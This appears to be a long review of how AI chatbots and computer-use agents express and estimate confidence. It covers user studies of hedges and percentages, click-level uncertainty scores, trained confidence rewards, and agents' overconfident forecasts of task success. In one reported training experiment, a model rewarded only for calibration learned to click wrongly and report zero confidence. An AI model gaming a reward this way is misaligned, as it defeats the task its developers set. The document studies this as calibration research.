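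Readers disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, all under 30, and showed them designs for confidence indicators. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

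Someone who takes "85% confident" to mean "already checked" will check too little. Users of a computer-use agent could also mistake "85%" beside a running task for the task's progress. Stating what the figure refers to, as in "85% likely to be the office address", would prevent most of these misreadings.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, either correctly or incorrectly. Most screenshots included an indicator: a label reading high or low confidence, the same message in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons combined with confident or doubtful wording. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated their trust and overall impression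 again.

The indicators had little effect. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The gap did not vary detectably with the format, so even "30%" seems to have lowered few people's trust. People initially trusted answers with confidence labels slightly more than those with percentages, contrary to the interviewees' preference. But a format that raises trust in right and wrong answers alike does not help people tell them apart, so the extra trust doesn't make labels better.

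Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The overall loss was larger among people who had seen high confidence, probably partly because their trust had started higher. In the interviews, people said they could accept low confidence in an answer that proved correct, but high confidence in a wrong one might make them stop using the system.

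The experiment probably understates how much an indicator can affect people, because participants had no decision to make. Kim and colleagues did ask participants to submit an answer, and a few words of doubt changed what some of them submitted.

### Marking the doubtful part

One interviewee suggested that a chatbot should highlight the passages that most needed checking. Neither a single confidence figure for a whole answer nor a hedge at the beginning can show readers which passages those are.

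*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) studied tools that suggest code, and compared highlighting the tokens the model had found improbable with highlighting the tokens a programmer would probably need to edit. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, highlighting the code likely to need editing helped programmers finish faster, and they preferred it. The paper's title suggests that highlights based on the model's probabilities alone were inadequate.

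This is probably because a token can be improbable without being wrong. A variable may have several equally good names, as Kazakhstan's capital did. For the ink order, the equivalent would be to highlight the delivery address because the user may want to change it, even if the model gave it a high probability.

Highlighting also has a drawback. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct responses. So there is no sign that highlights avoid the trade-off between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. They will do harm wherever they draw attention to correct text.

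### When the doubt matches the errors

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so their experiment didn't test how people respond to hedges that usually appear on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this from their second experiment by keeping only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low token probability. In this subset, readers' confidence was better calibrated than with the usual explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both measures generally remained worse than the model's own. The result is promising, but it is a simulation. Participants didn't use a system whose hedges were consistently reliable, so they had no chance to learn that the hedges could be trusted.

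Zhou and colleagues did give people that chance in another version of the capital-city game. Participants played 50 rounds, saw the agent's whole answer, and learned the result of their decision after each round. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. Half of the answers were wrong, so participants could score above zero only by using the agent's wording to tell right answers from wrong ones. One group of 25 played with an agent that sounded sure only when it was right. For another group, the agent confidently gave five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and was then reliable for the remaining 30.

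The five confident errors lowered scores in the early rounds, and scores stayed lower afterwards, when the agent's wording again showed perfectly whether its answers were right. A third group saw five right answers with needless hedges and also scored worse during those early rounds. The groups were small, and the researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants as a way to filter out people who weren't trying. Still, the result is a reason to correct an agent's calibration before users first see it, because they may not go back to relying on its wording after a later fix.

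### Hedges in real conversations

In real conversations, users seem to check hedged answers only slightly more often than unhedged ones. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, drawn from two collections of conversations. A language model classified the messages. In about 369,000 pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for evidence or confirmation (checking) or disputed the answer (challenging). In the rest, the user carried on.

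After adjusting for the topic, the model, the length of the answer and its place in the conversation, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after answers that expressed uncertainty, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, the area closest to computer-use agents' work, hedged answers were followed by 8% more checking but 14% less challenging, relative to accepting. These users may treat a hedge as an invitation to work on the problem together, though the data can't confirm this.

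These figures do not show that hedges caused the checking, because models may hedge more on difficult questions, which people would query anyway. Someone who looked up the answer elsewhere without saying so and then continued counts as having accepted it. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the classifier's labels for checking and challenging, but nobody measured how many cases the classifier missed.

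Even so, the small association fits the other results. Hedges had their largest effect when people saw only the phrase, a moderate effect when they also had a full answer and could search the web, and a small one in ordinary conversation. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that the extra information weakened the effect. But a computer-use agent's user also has a screen, a trace and a half-finished task to look at, so developers shouldn't expect a hedge in a comment to have as much effect as it had in the trivia game.

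### From answers to actions

Participants in these experiments had little to do except judge the answer. Warren and colleagues made people look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, and Kim and colleagues' participants spent about two minutes on each question. A user who delegates a long task, however, may be in a meeting when the agent writes "I'm not sure this is the right address", and may find the comment later among hundreds of others or never see it.

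The answers in these experiments were also independent, so a participant who accepted the wrong capital in one round could still get the next one right. An agent's mistakes carry over into later steps, so its user has to decide whether to trust everything built on a doubtful step. Participants in these experiments didn't have to make that decision.

Checking also took no effort in the trivia games, because participants who chose to look something up did not actually have to do it. In *REL-A.I*, they also knew that their score would not affect their pay. Checking an agent's work, however, can mean opening the shop's website, finding the order and comparing product codes, which may take as long as placing the order by hand. People might therefore ignore hedges that they would have acted on in an experiment, or give up on the agent and do the task themselves.

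Above all, the system had not yet acted on the participants' behalf. A reader who doubts a medical answer can choose not to follow it. If an agent expresses doubt after placing an order, the user has to cancel it or arrange a return. The agent could instead ask before it acts, although a question, unlike a hedge, holds up the work until someone replies. *Is That Clear?* (2026) examines how clarifying questions affect people's interactions with language models.

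## Estimating confidence in a single click

To ask or hedge at the right moment, an agent needs to estimate how likely its next action is to be right. Most research on this concerns single clicks, because they are easy to score. The model gets a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the font menu", and its click counts as correct if it lands inside a predefined box around the right element. Such a test doesn't measure whether clicking that element serves the user's task.

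Two test sets appear throughout this research. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 tasks from 23 professional desktop programs, such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, with small targets on large, crowded screens. ScreenSpot-v2 has 1,272 easier tasks on phones, websites and ordinary desktop programs.

### How an average hides doubt about position

Many agents write a click as text, for example "click(502, 318)", and the model produces the numbers one digit at a time. Each digit therefore has a token probability, as "Ast" did in the example of Kazakhstan's capital. Most of the reply is the action name, brackets, commas and other text that hardly ever varies, so averaging the probabilities over the whole reply would mostly reflect that text rather than the coordinates.

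In a hypothetical 30-token reply, the model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of the 24 tokens of fixed wording, only 0.40 to the first digit, and 0.90 to each of the other five digits. The average is about 0.96, despite the low probability of the digit that determines which part of the screen the agent will click.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, measured this effect in MAI-UI-8B, a small model for graphical interfaces with public weights. Its average token probability was 0.939 on ScreenSpot-Pro, where 49.4% of its clicks were right, and 0.952 on ScreenSpot-v2, where 94.5% were right. A developer watching the average would barely notice if the agent moved from screens like those in ScreenSpot-v2 to the much harder ones in ScreenSpot-Pro. EvoCUA-8B, another small model, averaged 0.833 on ScreenSpot-Pro and got 35.2% of its clicks right.

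### Weighting digits by their place

A better score uses only the digits. For each digit, the developer computes an entropy, H, with the semantic entropy formula, but replaces the share of samples in each group with the model's probability for each possible digit. H is zero if the model is certain of the digit and about 2.30 if all ten digits are equally likely.

Averaging these entropies still treats the digits as equally important, which they aren't. On a grid that runs from 0 to 999, changing 502 to 602 moves the click by a tenth of the screen's width, probably onto something else. Changing 502 to 508 probably leaves it on the same button. Li and colleagues therefore weight each digit's entropy by its place value. They call the result PACE (place-aware coordinate entropy). For one three-digit coordinate,

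PACE = −(100 × H of hundreds + 10 × H of tens + 1 × H of units) ÷ 111

The confidence score for a whole click is the sum of both coordinates' weighted entropies, divided by 222 and negated so that a higher score means more confidence.

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with two clicks that EvoCUA-8B made in Stata, a statistics program. They do not state the entropies of the tens digits, but these can be inferred from the averages.

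| | Correct click | Wrong click |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of hundreds digit | 0.19 | 2.06 |
| Entropy of tens digit (implied) | 1.75 | 0.43 |
| Entropy of units digit | 2.29 | 0.27 |
| Plain average | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Average weighted by place | 0.35 | 1.90 |

For the correct click, the model spread its probability almost evenly over ten units digits, but these candidates were only one pixel apart. For the wrong click, it split its probability among five hundreds digits, which put the candidates 100 pixels apart. The plain average makes the correct click look more doubtful. Before the minus sign is applied, the weighted average is (100 × 0.19 + 10 × 1.75 + 2.29) ÷ 111, or 0.35, for the correct click and 1.90 for the wrong one, so the wrong click now looks more doubtful. When Li and colleagues asked the model whether each click was correct, it gave both a 98% probability of being right.

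### How well PACE ranks clicks

PACE had the best AUROC of the 13 scores that Li and colleagues compared on three small models. The table shows some of the results on ScreenSpot-Pro. The "Cost" column gives the amount of computation relative to making the click once.

| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 | 1× |
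| Probability of "correct" when asked | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 2× |
| Average token probability, whole reply | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.816 | 1× |
| Average entropy, whole reply | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 | 1× |
| Scatter of ten sampled clicks (SafeGround) | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 | 10× |
| Average entropy, digits only | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 | 1× |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 | 1× |

On average, entropy over the whole reply scores 0.793, entropy over the digits 0.827 and PACE 0.849. More than half of the improvement comes from ignoring tokens other than digits, and PACE's weighting adds about 0.02. For EvoCUA-8B, the gain from weighting is small enough to be due to chance. On ScreenSpot-v2, weighting helped more, by an average of 0.066 across eight models, but PACE scored 0.837 for one model and only 0.596 for MAI-UI-8B. A developer therefore can't assume that PACE will pick out the few errors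 of a model that is usually right.

These AUROC figures seem to come from an easier set of clicks than the accuracy figures do. The half of EvoCUA-8B's clicks with the highest PACE scores was 81% right, which would make at least 40.5% of all its clicks right, but its overall accuracy is given as 35.2%. Li and colleagues apply the weighting only to replies with exactly three digit tokens in each coordinate, which may explain the difference. The scores can still be compared fairly if they all cover the same clicks, but the absolute figures may not hold for all of the model's clicks.

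PACE is better at detecting large misses than small ones. For misses of 150 pixels or more, it beat the plain average of the digits on all three models, for example by 0.920 to 0.858 on EvoCUA-8B. For misses under 50 pixels, the plain average was better on two of the three. When EvoCUA-8B's click and the centre of the target had the same hundreds digit on both axes, the tens digit best indicated whether the click was right. Small misses matter in the ink order because clicking "Buy now" instead of "Add to basket" may be a miss of only a few dozen pixels.

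The weighting can also exaggerate doubt near multiples of 100. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to the coordinates 499 and 501, which are two pixels apart. The hundreds digit is then equally likely to be "4" or "5", which gives it an entropy of 0.69. PACE gives this entropy nearly full weight, although either click would probably hit the target. Developers can check for this problem by seeing whether false alarms cluster around multiples of 100.

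PACE also assumes that the model writes coordinates on a fixed scale, with one token per digit. For a model that writes pixel positions on screens of varying size, the weighting produced a slightly worse ranking than a plain average. If a model's tokens contain several digits, PACE can't weight the digits separately. On a phone screen of 924 × 2,100 pixels, the thousands digit hardly varies, so giving it the most weight lost most of the benefit. PACE improved the AUROC by 0.020 with that digit and 0.061 without it. Li and colleagues recommend the plain average where the digits have no stable meaning.

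PACE's score only ranks clicks by uncertainty, so a weighted entropy of 0.35 doesn't mean a 35% chance of error. Before showing users a percentage, a developer has to collect clicks marked as right or wrong, group them by score, and measure how often the clicks in each group were right.

### Training a model to state its confidence in a click

HyperClick is a training method that makes the model output a confidence figure along with the click. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that accepts images, in versions with three and seven billion parameters. The model outputs a point and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and training favours those of its attempts that earn the most reward:

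reward = format + correctness + 1 − (q − target)²

The format term is 1 if the reply follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The correctness term is 1 if the point is inside the element's box and 0 otherwise. The last part rewards the model for a confidence close to a target, which is highest when the click is at the centre of the element:

target = exp(−½ × [(horizontal distance ÷ σx)² + (vertical distance ÷ σy)²])

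The distances are from the click to the centre of the box. In the main version, σx is a quarter of the box's width and σy is a quarter of its height, so the target falls more gradually across a large button than a small one. The target is zero outside the box.

On a button 80 pixels wide and 24 high, a click at the centre has a confidence target of 1. At the same height, a click 20 pixels to the side has a target of 0.61, and one just inside the edge has a target of about 0.14. All three clicks press the button, but even if a model were certain that its click near the edge would work, it would score highest by reporting 14% confidence. If correct clicks were spread evenly over the button, their average target would be about 0.36.

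The target therefore measures how central the click is, not how likely it is to work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it "is not intended to be an absolute probability" and describe it as a guide for ranking clicks. But users who see "36% confident" beside a click will read it as the chance of success, and a program that compares the number with a threshold will treat it the same way.

Setting the target to 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss would fix this. The reward would then match the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues, apart from the format term and a constant, and the model would do best by reporting its actual chance of hitting the element. Zhang and colleagues tried this version and got 92.7% accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2, compared with 93.7% for the centre-weighted target and 92.3% with no confidence reward. They report only accuracy for this comparison, so it is unclear which target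 produces better calibrated confidence.

When they rewarded the model only for how well its confidence matched whether its click was correct, its accuracy fell to 2.1%, because it learned to click the wrong place and report zero confidence. Damani and colleagues had warned of this danger.

Zhang and colleagues measured the calibration of stated confidence on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Model | ECE |
|---|---|
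| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.631 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 0.589 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 0.481 |
| HyperClick-7B | 0.249 |

HyperClick's confidence figures are much closer to its actual success rate, but they are still off by 25 percentage points on average. By a rough estimate, more than half of the improvement comes from clicking more accurately rather than from judging its own clicks better. HyperClick gets 48.2% of these clicks right, compared with 26.8% for the Qwen model it started from. If the Qwen model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 0.90, and raising its accuracy to 48.2% without changing that confidence would have cut its ECE to about 0.42. Zhang and colleagues don't report an AUROC, so it is hard to compare how well HyperClick and PACE find errors.

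A model can report different confidence figures for the same click. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the click and had the model generate its confidence eight times with some randomness, the variance was about 0.02. They consider this stable, but it corresponds to a typical deviation of about 14 percentage points, enough to move many clicks across a threshold. Turning off the randomness makes the figure repeatable but not more accurate.

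### Whether a good method stays good

Li and colleagues tested PACE mainly on small models, and Zhang and colleagues measured calibration for only one version of HyperClick. A developer with a different model needs to know whether the best method in such a test is likely to be the best elsewhere. To find out, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues built the Argus benchmark, presented in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026). It applies 27 methods to 16 combinations of four open models (whose weights anyone can download) and four sets of click tasks: the two ScreenSpot sets, OSWorld-G (desktop tasks) and UI-Vision (tasks where finding the right element takes more reasoning).

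For open models, the most dependable methods use the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. A developer records these numbers for a few hundred clicks, marks each click as right or wrong, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from the numbers. Probes and closely related methods had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 16 combinations, with scores between 0.76 and 0.89. In the other three, the best methods were two that combine token probabilities with agreement among samples and one that averages the entropy of the tokens.

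Kumar and colleagues then ranked all the methods within each combination and calculated the correlations between the rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The correlation averaged 0.705 over all pairs of open-model combinations, 0.79 for the same model on different tasks, and 0.69 for different models on the same tasks. A method that works well for an open model on web pages is therefore a reasonable first choice for the same model on desktop software.

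The rankings hardly carried over to closed models, which developers can use only through a company's servers. Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only eight of the 27 methods could run on these models, because their token probabilities and hidden states aren't available. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.08 with those of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with individual values from −0.76 to 0.88. Having fewer methods to rank doesn't explain the drop, because the open models' rankings of the same eight methods still had a correlation of 0.62 with one another. With only eight methods, each individual correlation is imprecise, and Claude's rankings closely resembled the open model's on two of the four sets. But the results offered no way to predict which closed model would behave like the open one. The closed models' rankings also differed from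 one another, with an average correlation of 0.13.

The best method also depends on what the developer wants to detect. A click that lands beside the target is often harmless, but one on an unrelated control may not be, so Kumar and colleagues tested how well each method ranked wrong clicks by their distance from the target. For open models, the same method was best at both this ranking and separating right clicks from wrong ones in only 2 of the 16 combinations.

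### Drawing a region around the click

An agent can express its confidence in a click as a circle that probably contains the centre of the target, rather than as a number. Argus includes a method for this based on conformal prediction, which sets error margins from past errors. The developer takes a set of clicks whose targets are known, measures the distance from each click to the centre of its target, and finds the distance that 90% of them don't exceed. Circles of that radius around new clicks should contain the centre of the target about 90% of the time. The method needs no assumption about why the model makes errors, but the new clicks have to resemble the original set.

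For hard tasks, the circles are too large to be useful. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the open models needed radii of 833 to 1,547 pixels for 90% coverage. Even the smallest of these circles has more than a quarter of the area of a 4K screen. On ScreenSpot-v2, the radii were 132 to 269 pixels, still wide enough to include several buttons.

The fixed radius is so large partly because it is the same for easy and difficult clicks. A variant uses a smaller radius for clicks with a high confidence score and a larger one for clicks with a low score. How much this helps depends on the score. In the examples that Kumar and colleagues list, the radius shrank by 20% to 35%, including a drop from 743 to 481 pixels for one model on OSWorld-G. They say the reduction is 40% to 60% when the confidence score is well calibrated.

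The coverage guarantee fails when new clicks are unlike the ones used to set the radius. Kumar and colleagues found slightly low coverage with Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, where circles meant to cover 95%, 90% and 80% of targets covered 92.6%, 88.4% and 79.5%. They suspect the cause was a difference between the calibration and test clicks. An agent in use will probably meet larger differences, for example when a shop redesigns its pages or the company behind the model updates it. The developer then needs new marked clicks to reset the radius, because the old one no longer guarantees the intended coverage.

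Coverage of 90% is an average over all clicks, so it could be 99% on large buttons and 60% on small icons. A circle can also contain the centre of the target when the click has missed, so "90% coverage" doesn't mean a 90% chance that the click is right. The circle would be better used to check for other controls near the click. If it contains both "Add to basket" and "Buy now", the agent has reason to zoom in before clicking.

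### Why results for stated confidence disagree

Results differ widely on how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether its click is correct. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 was worse than guessing for all three models, with AUROCs between 0.395 and 0.463. In Argus, Gemini's stated confidence on ScreenSpot-v2 reached an AUROC of 0.966, the highest of any method on any closed model.

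Much of the difference comes from the models. Argus asked all three groups of models for confidence in the same way. The average AUROC was 0.539 for open models that specialise in clicking, 0.597 for general open models and 0.684 for closed models. A model trained mainly to produce coordinates may have lost some ability to answer other questions. Zhang and colleagues noted that the UI-TARS models follow instructions poorly, and had to ask them for their confidence in a separate message.

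Not all closed models are good at this either. The following table compares the AUROC of stated confidence with that of agreement, averaged over the four sets of tasks. Agreement is the share of extra sampled clicks that land within 50 pixels of the original one. Kumar and colleagues drew five samples for each click.

| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement among clicks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
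| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Gemini raises the average for the closed models, but Claude's stated confidence was about as unreliable as that of the open models. Being closed therefore doesn't make a model's stated confidence reliable.

Gemini's best result also needs some caution. The model got only 44.7% of the clicks right on ScreenSpot-v2, an easy set on which GPT-5.4 scored 87.0% and the four open models scored between 88% and 96%. Kumar and colleagues report that Gemini mixed two coordinate systems in about a tenth of its clicks, which made those replies unusable. Its confidence on this set was nearly all-or-nothing. Of 273 scored clicks, 125 had high confidence, and 95% of those were right. The other 148 had the lowest possible confidence, and only 2% of those were right.

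Kumar and colleagues conclude that this was a genuine signal. But they also report that Gemini left out its confidence in about half of its calls, which is hard to reconcile with 273 of the 300 clicks in this subset having a score. One possible explanation is that the scoring treated a missing confidence as maximum doubt. If those replies also tended to contain unusable clicks, the AUROC would partly measure how well the method detects badly formed replies. Tao and colleagues found a similar artefact in small models' hedges. Gemini also did well on two other sets (0.817 and 0.880) but reached only 0.636 on UI-Vision.

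All the closed models answered from a single view of the screenshot, without tools. This way, GPT-5.4 got 36.7% of ScreenSpot-Pro right, while a version that could crop and zoom repeatedly got 85.4%. A deployed agent that zooms in before clicking will make different errors, and its confidence may predict them better or worse.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how much access the developer has to the model.

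| Access | Where to start | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Text replies only | Stated confidence and agreement among sampled clicks | Extra calls to the model |
| Token probabilities | PACE, or the plain average over the digits | The probabilities of the coordinate tokens |
| Hidden states | A probe, with PACE for comparison | Marked clicks to train the probe |
| Ability to retrain | A confidence reward with a hit-or-miss target | Training data and computing power |

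With a closed model, the developer should test both stated confidence and agreement, because each was the better choice for at least one company's model. Results from an open model can't replace this test. Kumar and colleagues also tried asking in two steps, first for the click and then for the confidence. This raised Claude's AUROC from 0.524 to 0.648 on ScreenSpot-v2 but lowered it from 0.695 to 0.604 on ScreenSpot-Pro. If neither method's AUROC is much above 0.5, as can happen with Claude, the agent should show no confidence figure for its clicks and instead check the screen after each one.

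If the developer has access to token probabilities, PACE adds the least overhead because it needs no extra calls or training. The developer should first check how the model writes its coordinates and use the plain average if the digits don't have fixed places.

Probes take more work than PACE, and it isn't clear that they are more accurate. Li and colleagues didn't test probes, and Argus doesn't include PACE. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the best hidden-state methods scored 0.88 to 0.89 and PACE scored 0.79 to 0.90, but on different models. A developer can start with PACE, collect clicks to check it, and then train a probe on those clicks.

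Retraining makes sense mainly for a team that is already training its own model. The hit-or-miss target is the better choice if users will see the number, because it trains the model to estimate the chance of success.

Whichever method the developer picks, they will need to convert its scores into probabilities, using marked clicks from the programs the agent will actually use. Argus set aside a fifth of each set for this, or about 316 clicks for ScreenSpot-Pro. Even so, the ECE on OSWorld-G stayed above 0.40 after the conversion for some hidden-state methods, though never for the ones that ranked the clicks best. The developer should therefore measure both AUROC and ECE on clicks not used in the conversion. These checks matter more if the same scores will also be used to estimate confidence in the whole run, because small errors in each click's probability can add up.

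## Estimating whether the whole task will succeed

The user who ordered printer ink wants to know whether the right cartridge will reach the office, and can't judge that from the agent's confidence in a single click. The simplest approach is to estimate the chance that each step is right and multiply the estimates. Researchers have also asked agents to forecast the result of the whole task, and have looked for signs of trouble in the run.

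### Multiplying the steps

In the earlier example, 20 steps at 98% each gave a 67% chance of a run without errors, assuming that an error in one step doesn't change the chance of errors in the others. At 95% per step, the chance is 36%. Small errors in the step estimates therefore lead to large errors in the forecast for the whole task. If the true figure is 95% per step but the agent reports 99%, its forecast for the task will be 82%, more than double the real chance.

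Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can give a very wrong estimate for a long task. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), agents make about 318 tool calls (requests to act or to look something up) on an OSWorld 2.0 task. If each call were right 98% of the time and any mistake ruined the task, agents would complete about one task in 600. The best agent in the June paper completed about one in five. Either its calls are right about 99.5% of the time or, more plausibly, many of its mistakes do no lasting harm.

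If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't repair its errors, it has a 36% chance of finishing a 20-step task. If it repairs half of its errors, that chance rises to 60%. Some failed steps don't need repair. *WebXSkill* (2026), which gives web agents stored sequences of actions, found that many sequences failed on a final click meant only to dismiss a menu. Agents still completed 80% of the affected tasks.

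Multiplying can also make a forecast too optimistic. The 95% may come from tests on ordinary screens, but after a mistake the agent may face a half-filled form or an unfamiliar page, where another mistake is more likely. A single false belief can also make a run fail even when every click is accurate. For example, an agent that takes "the office" to mean the company's old address may send the order there. The most common failure in WebXSkill was similar, in that the agent completed the workflow correctly but then reported the wrong answer.

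Step confidence can also be defined as the chance that the whole run will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses this definition, partly because several actions may be reasonable at the same point, so it is often unclear which step is "right". These confidences don't need to be multiplied together, because each one is already an estimate for the whole task.

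### Forecasts before, during and after the work

The most direct test of such forecasts used coding tasks rather than graphical interfaces. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models change existing software and the result is checked by running tests. The changes average 107 lines across about four files.

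A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success. It could read files but couldn't run the code or the tests. Before the work, it saw the task and the existing software. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the run so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the proposed change, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that told it to look for bugs first.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs |
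|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All of these averages are far too high. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks were below 30%.

The forecasts also did poorly at separating successes from failures. After the work, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. Before the work, when the agent had less information, it was slightly higher, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work because it doubted that anyone could find the exact name of a browser setting without outside documentation.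 It gave 82% after seeing a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

The overconfidence is well established, but with only 100 tasks, the advantage of forecasting early could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's intervals are about as wide, and Gemini succeeded on only 22 tasks.

The agents' confidence usually fell as they worked. Between the first and last checks, GPT's average forecast dropped from 67% to 47%, and Claude's dropped from 58% to 17%, which is below its real success rate. The forecasts fell in successful runs too. Claude's fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed, so a user could not have treated a larger drop as a sign that a run was failing.

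GPT's results show why developers shouldn't look at calibration alone. Its ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 during the run, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both points. The forecasts moved closer to the average success rate without getting better at identifying failures. Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though this result is also based on 22 successes.

### Looking for bugs and recalibrating

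Forecasts from a reviewer asked to look for bugs had a lower ECE than any others made before or after the work. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task that failed, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that requested an extra field from a library catalogue. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would drop the field before displaying it, and gave 25%. Reviewing for bugs cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

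A prompt like this can help by lowering confidence mainly in bad solutions, which gives the user new information, or by lowering every forecast by about the same amount. GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 points on failed ones, and its AUROC did not improve. Confidence fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones for Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8), but neither difference was statistically significant.

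For GPT, a developer could get the same benefit without changing the prompt. Platt scaling is a standard way of recalibrating scores using records of past successes and failures. It converts a score s into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

The developer chooses a and b so that the probabilities fit the recorded results as closely as possible. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, this cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from looking for bugs. Kaddour and colleagues don't mention setting aside tasks to check the fit, so the 0.01 may understate the error on new tasks. The correction also leaves the ranking as weak as before. With an AUROC of 0.58, most of the corrected forecasts are probably close to 35%, which is a fair estimate of GPT's overall success rate on these tasks but little help in choosing which solutions to check.

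Asking several models doesn't solve this problem either, because models that are all too optimistic will agree with one another. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction (success or failure) for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Other methods learn to predict success from the record of the run instead of correcting the agent's stated confidence. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a function to estimate the chance of success from the token probabilities across a whole run, including how they change between steps. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) makes the same kind of estimate for coding agents from the model's hidden states. Both need training runs labeled as successes or failures.

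A collection of forecasts and results for whole tasks is slow to build, because each run provides only one result. If 100 runs have forecasts near 80%, chance alone can move their observed success rate by about 8 points in either direction. With 20 runs, chance can move it by about 18 points. Repeating tasks also helps, since Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that the same agent often passes a task on one run and fails it on the next.

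The success and failure labels used to calibrate an agent can be wrong. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), human reviewers examined the results of 165 web tasks and found that the automatic checks had marked some successful runs as failures. If a checker rejects one success in ten, an agent that correctly forecasts an 80% chance of success will appear to succeed only 72% of the time. Recalibrating the agent against those results would make it underconfident.

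### Two kinds of doubt

One forecast for the whole task still doesn't show whether the agent doubts its own work or doesn't know what the user wants. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separated the two by asking the agent for two numbers at each step. One is its confidence that the next action will help complete the task. The other is its doubt about the request, where 0 means the user has specified everything, 0.5 means the user has left open a choice they probably care about, and 1 means critical details are missing. An agent could be 95% confident that clicking a cartridge will add it to the basket and still report a doubt of 0.5 because "the usual" could mean two products. It can then use the second number to decide whether to ask the user.

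Matsnev tested five models on WebShop (a simulated shop that the agent uses through text commands), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and REAL (simulations of 11 real websites). In versions of WebShop and ALFWorld, half of the requests were missing details. The study used three prompts. With the simplest, the agent gave a confidence figure at each step but could not see its earlier figures. With the second, the agent's history included those figures and its explanations. With the third, the agent also reported its doubt about the request.

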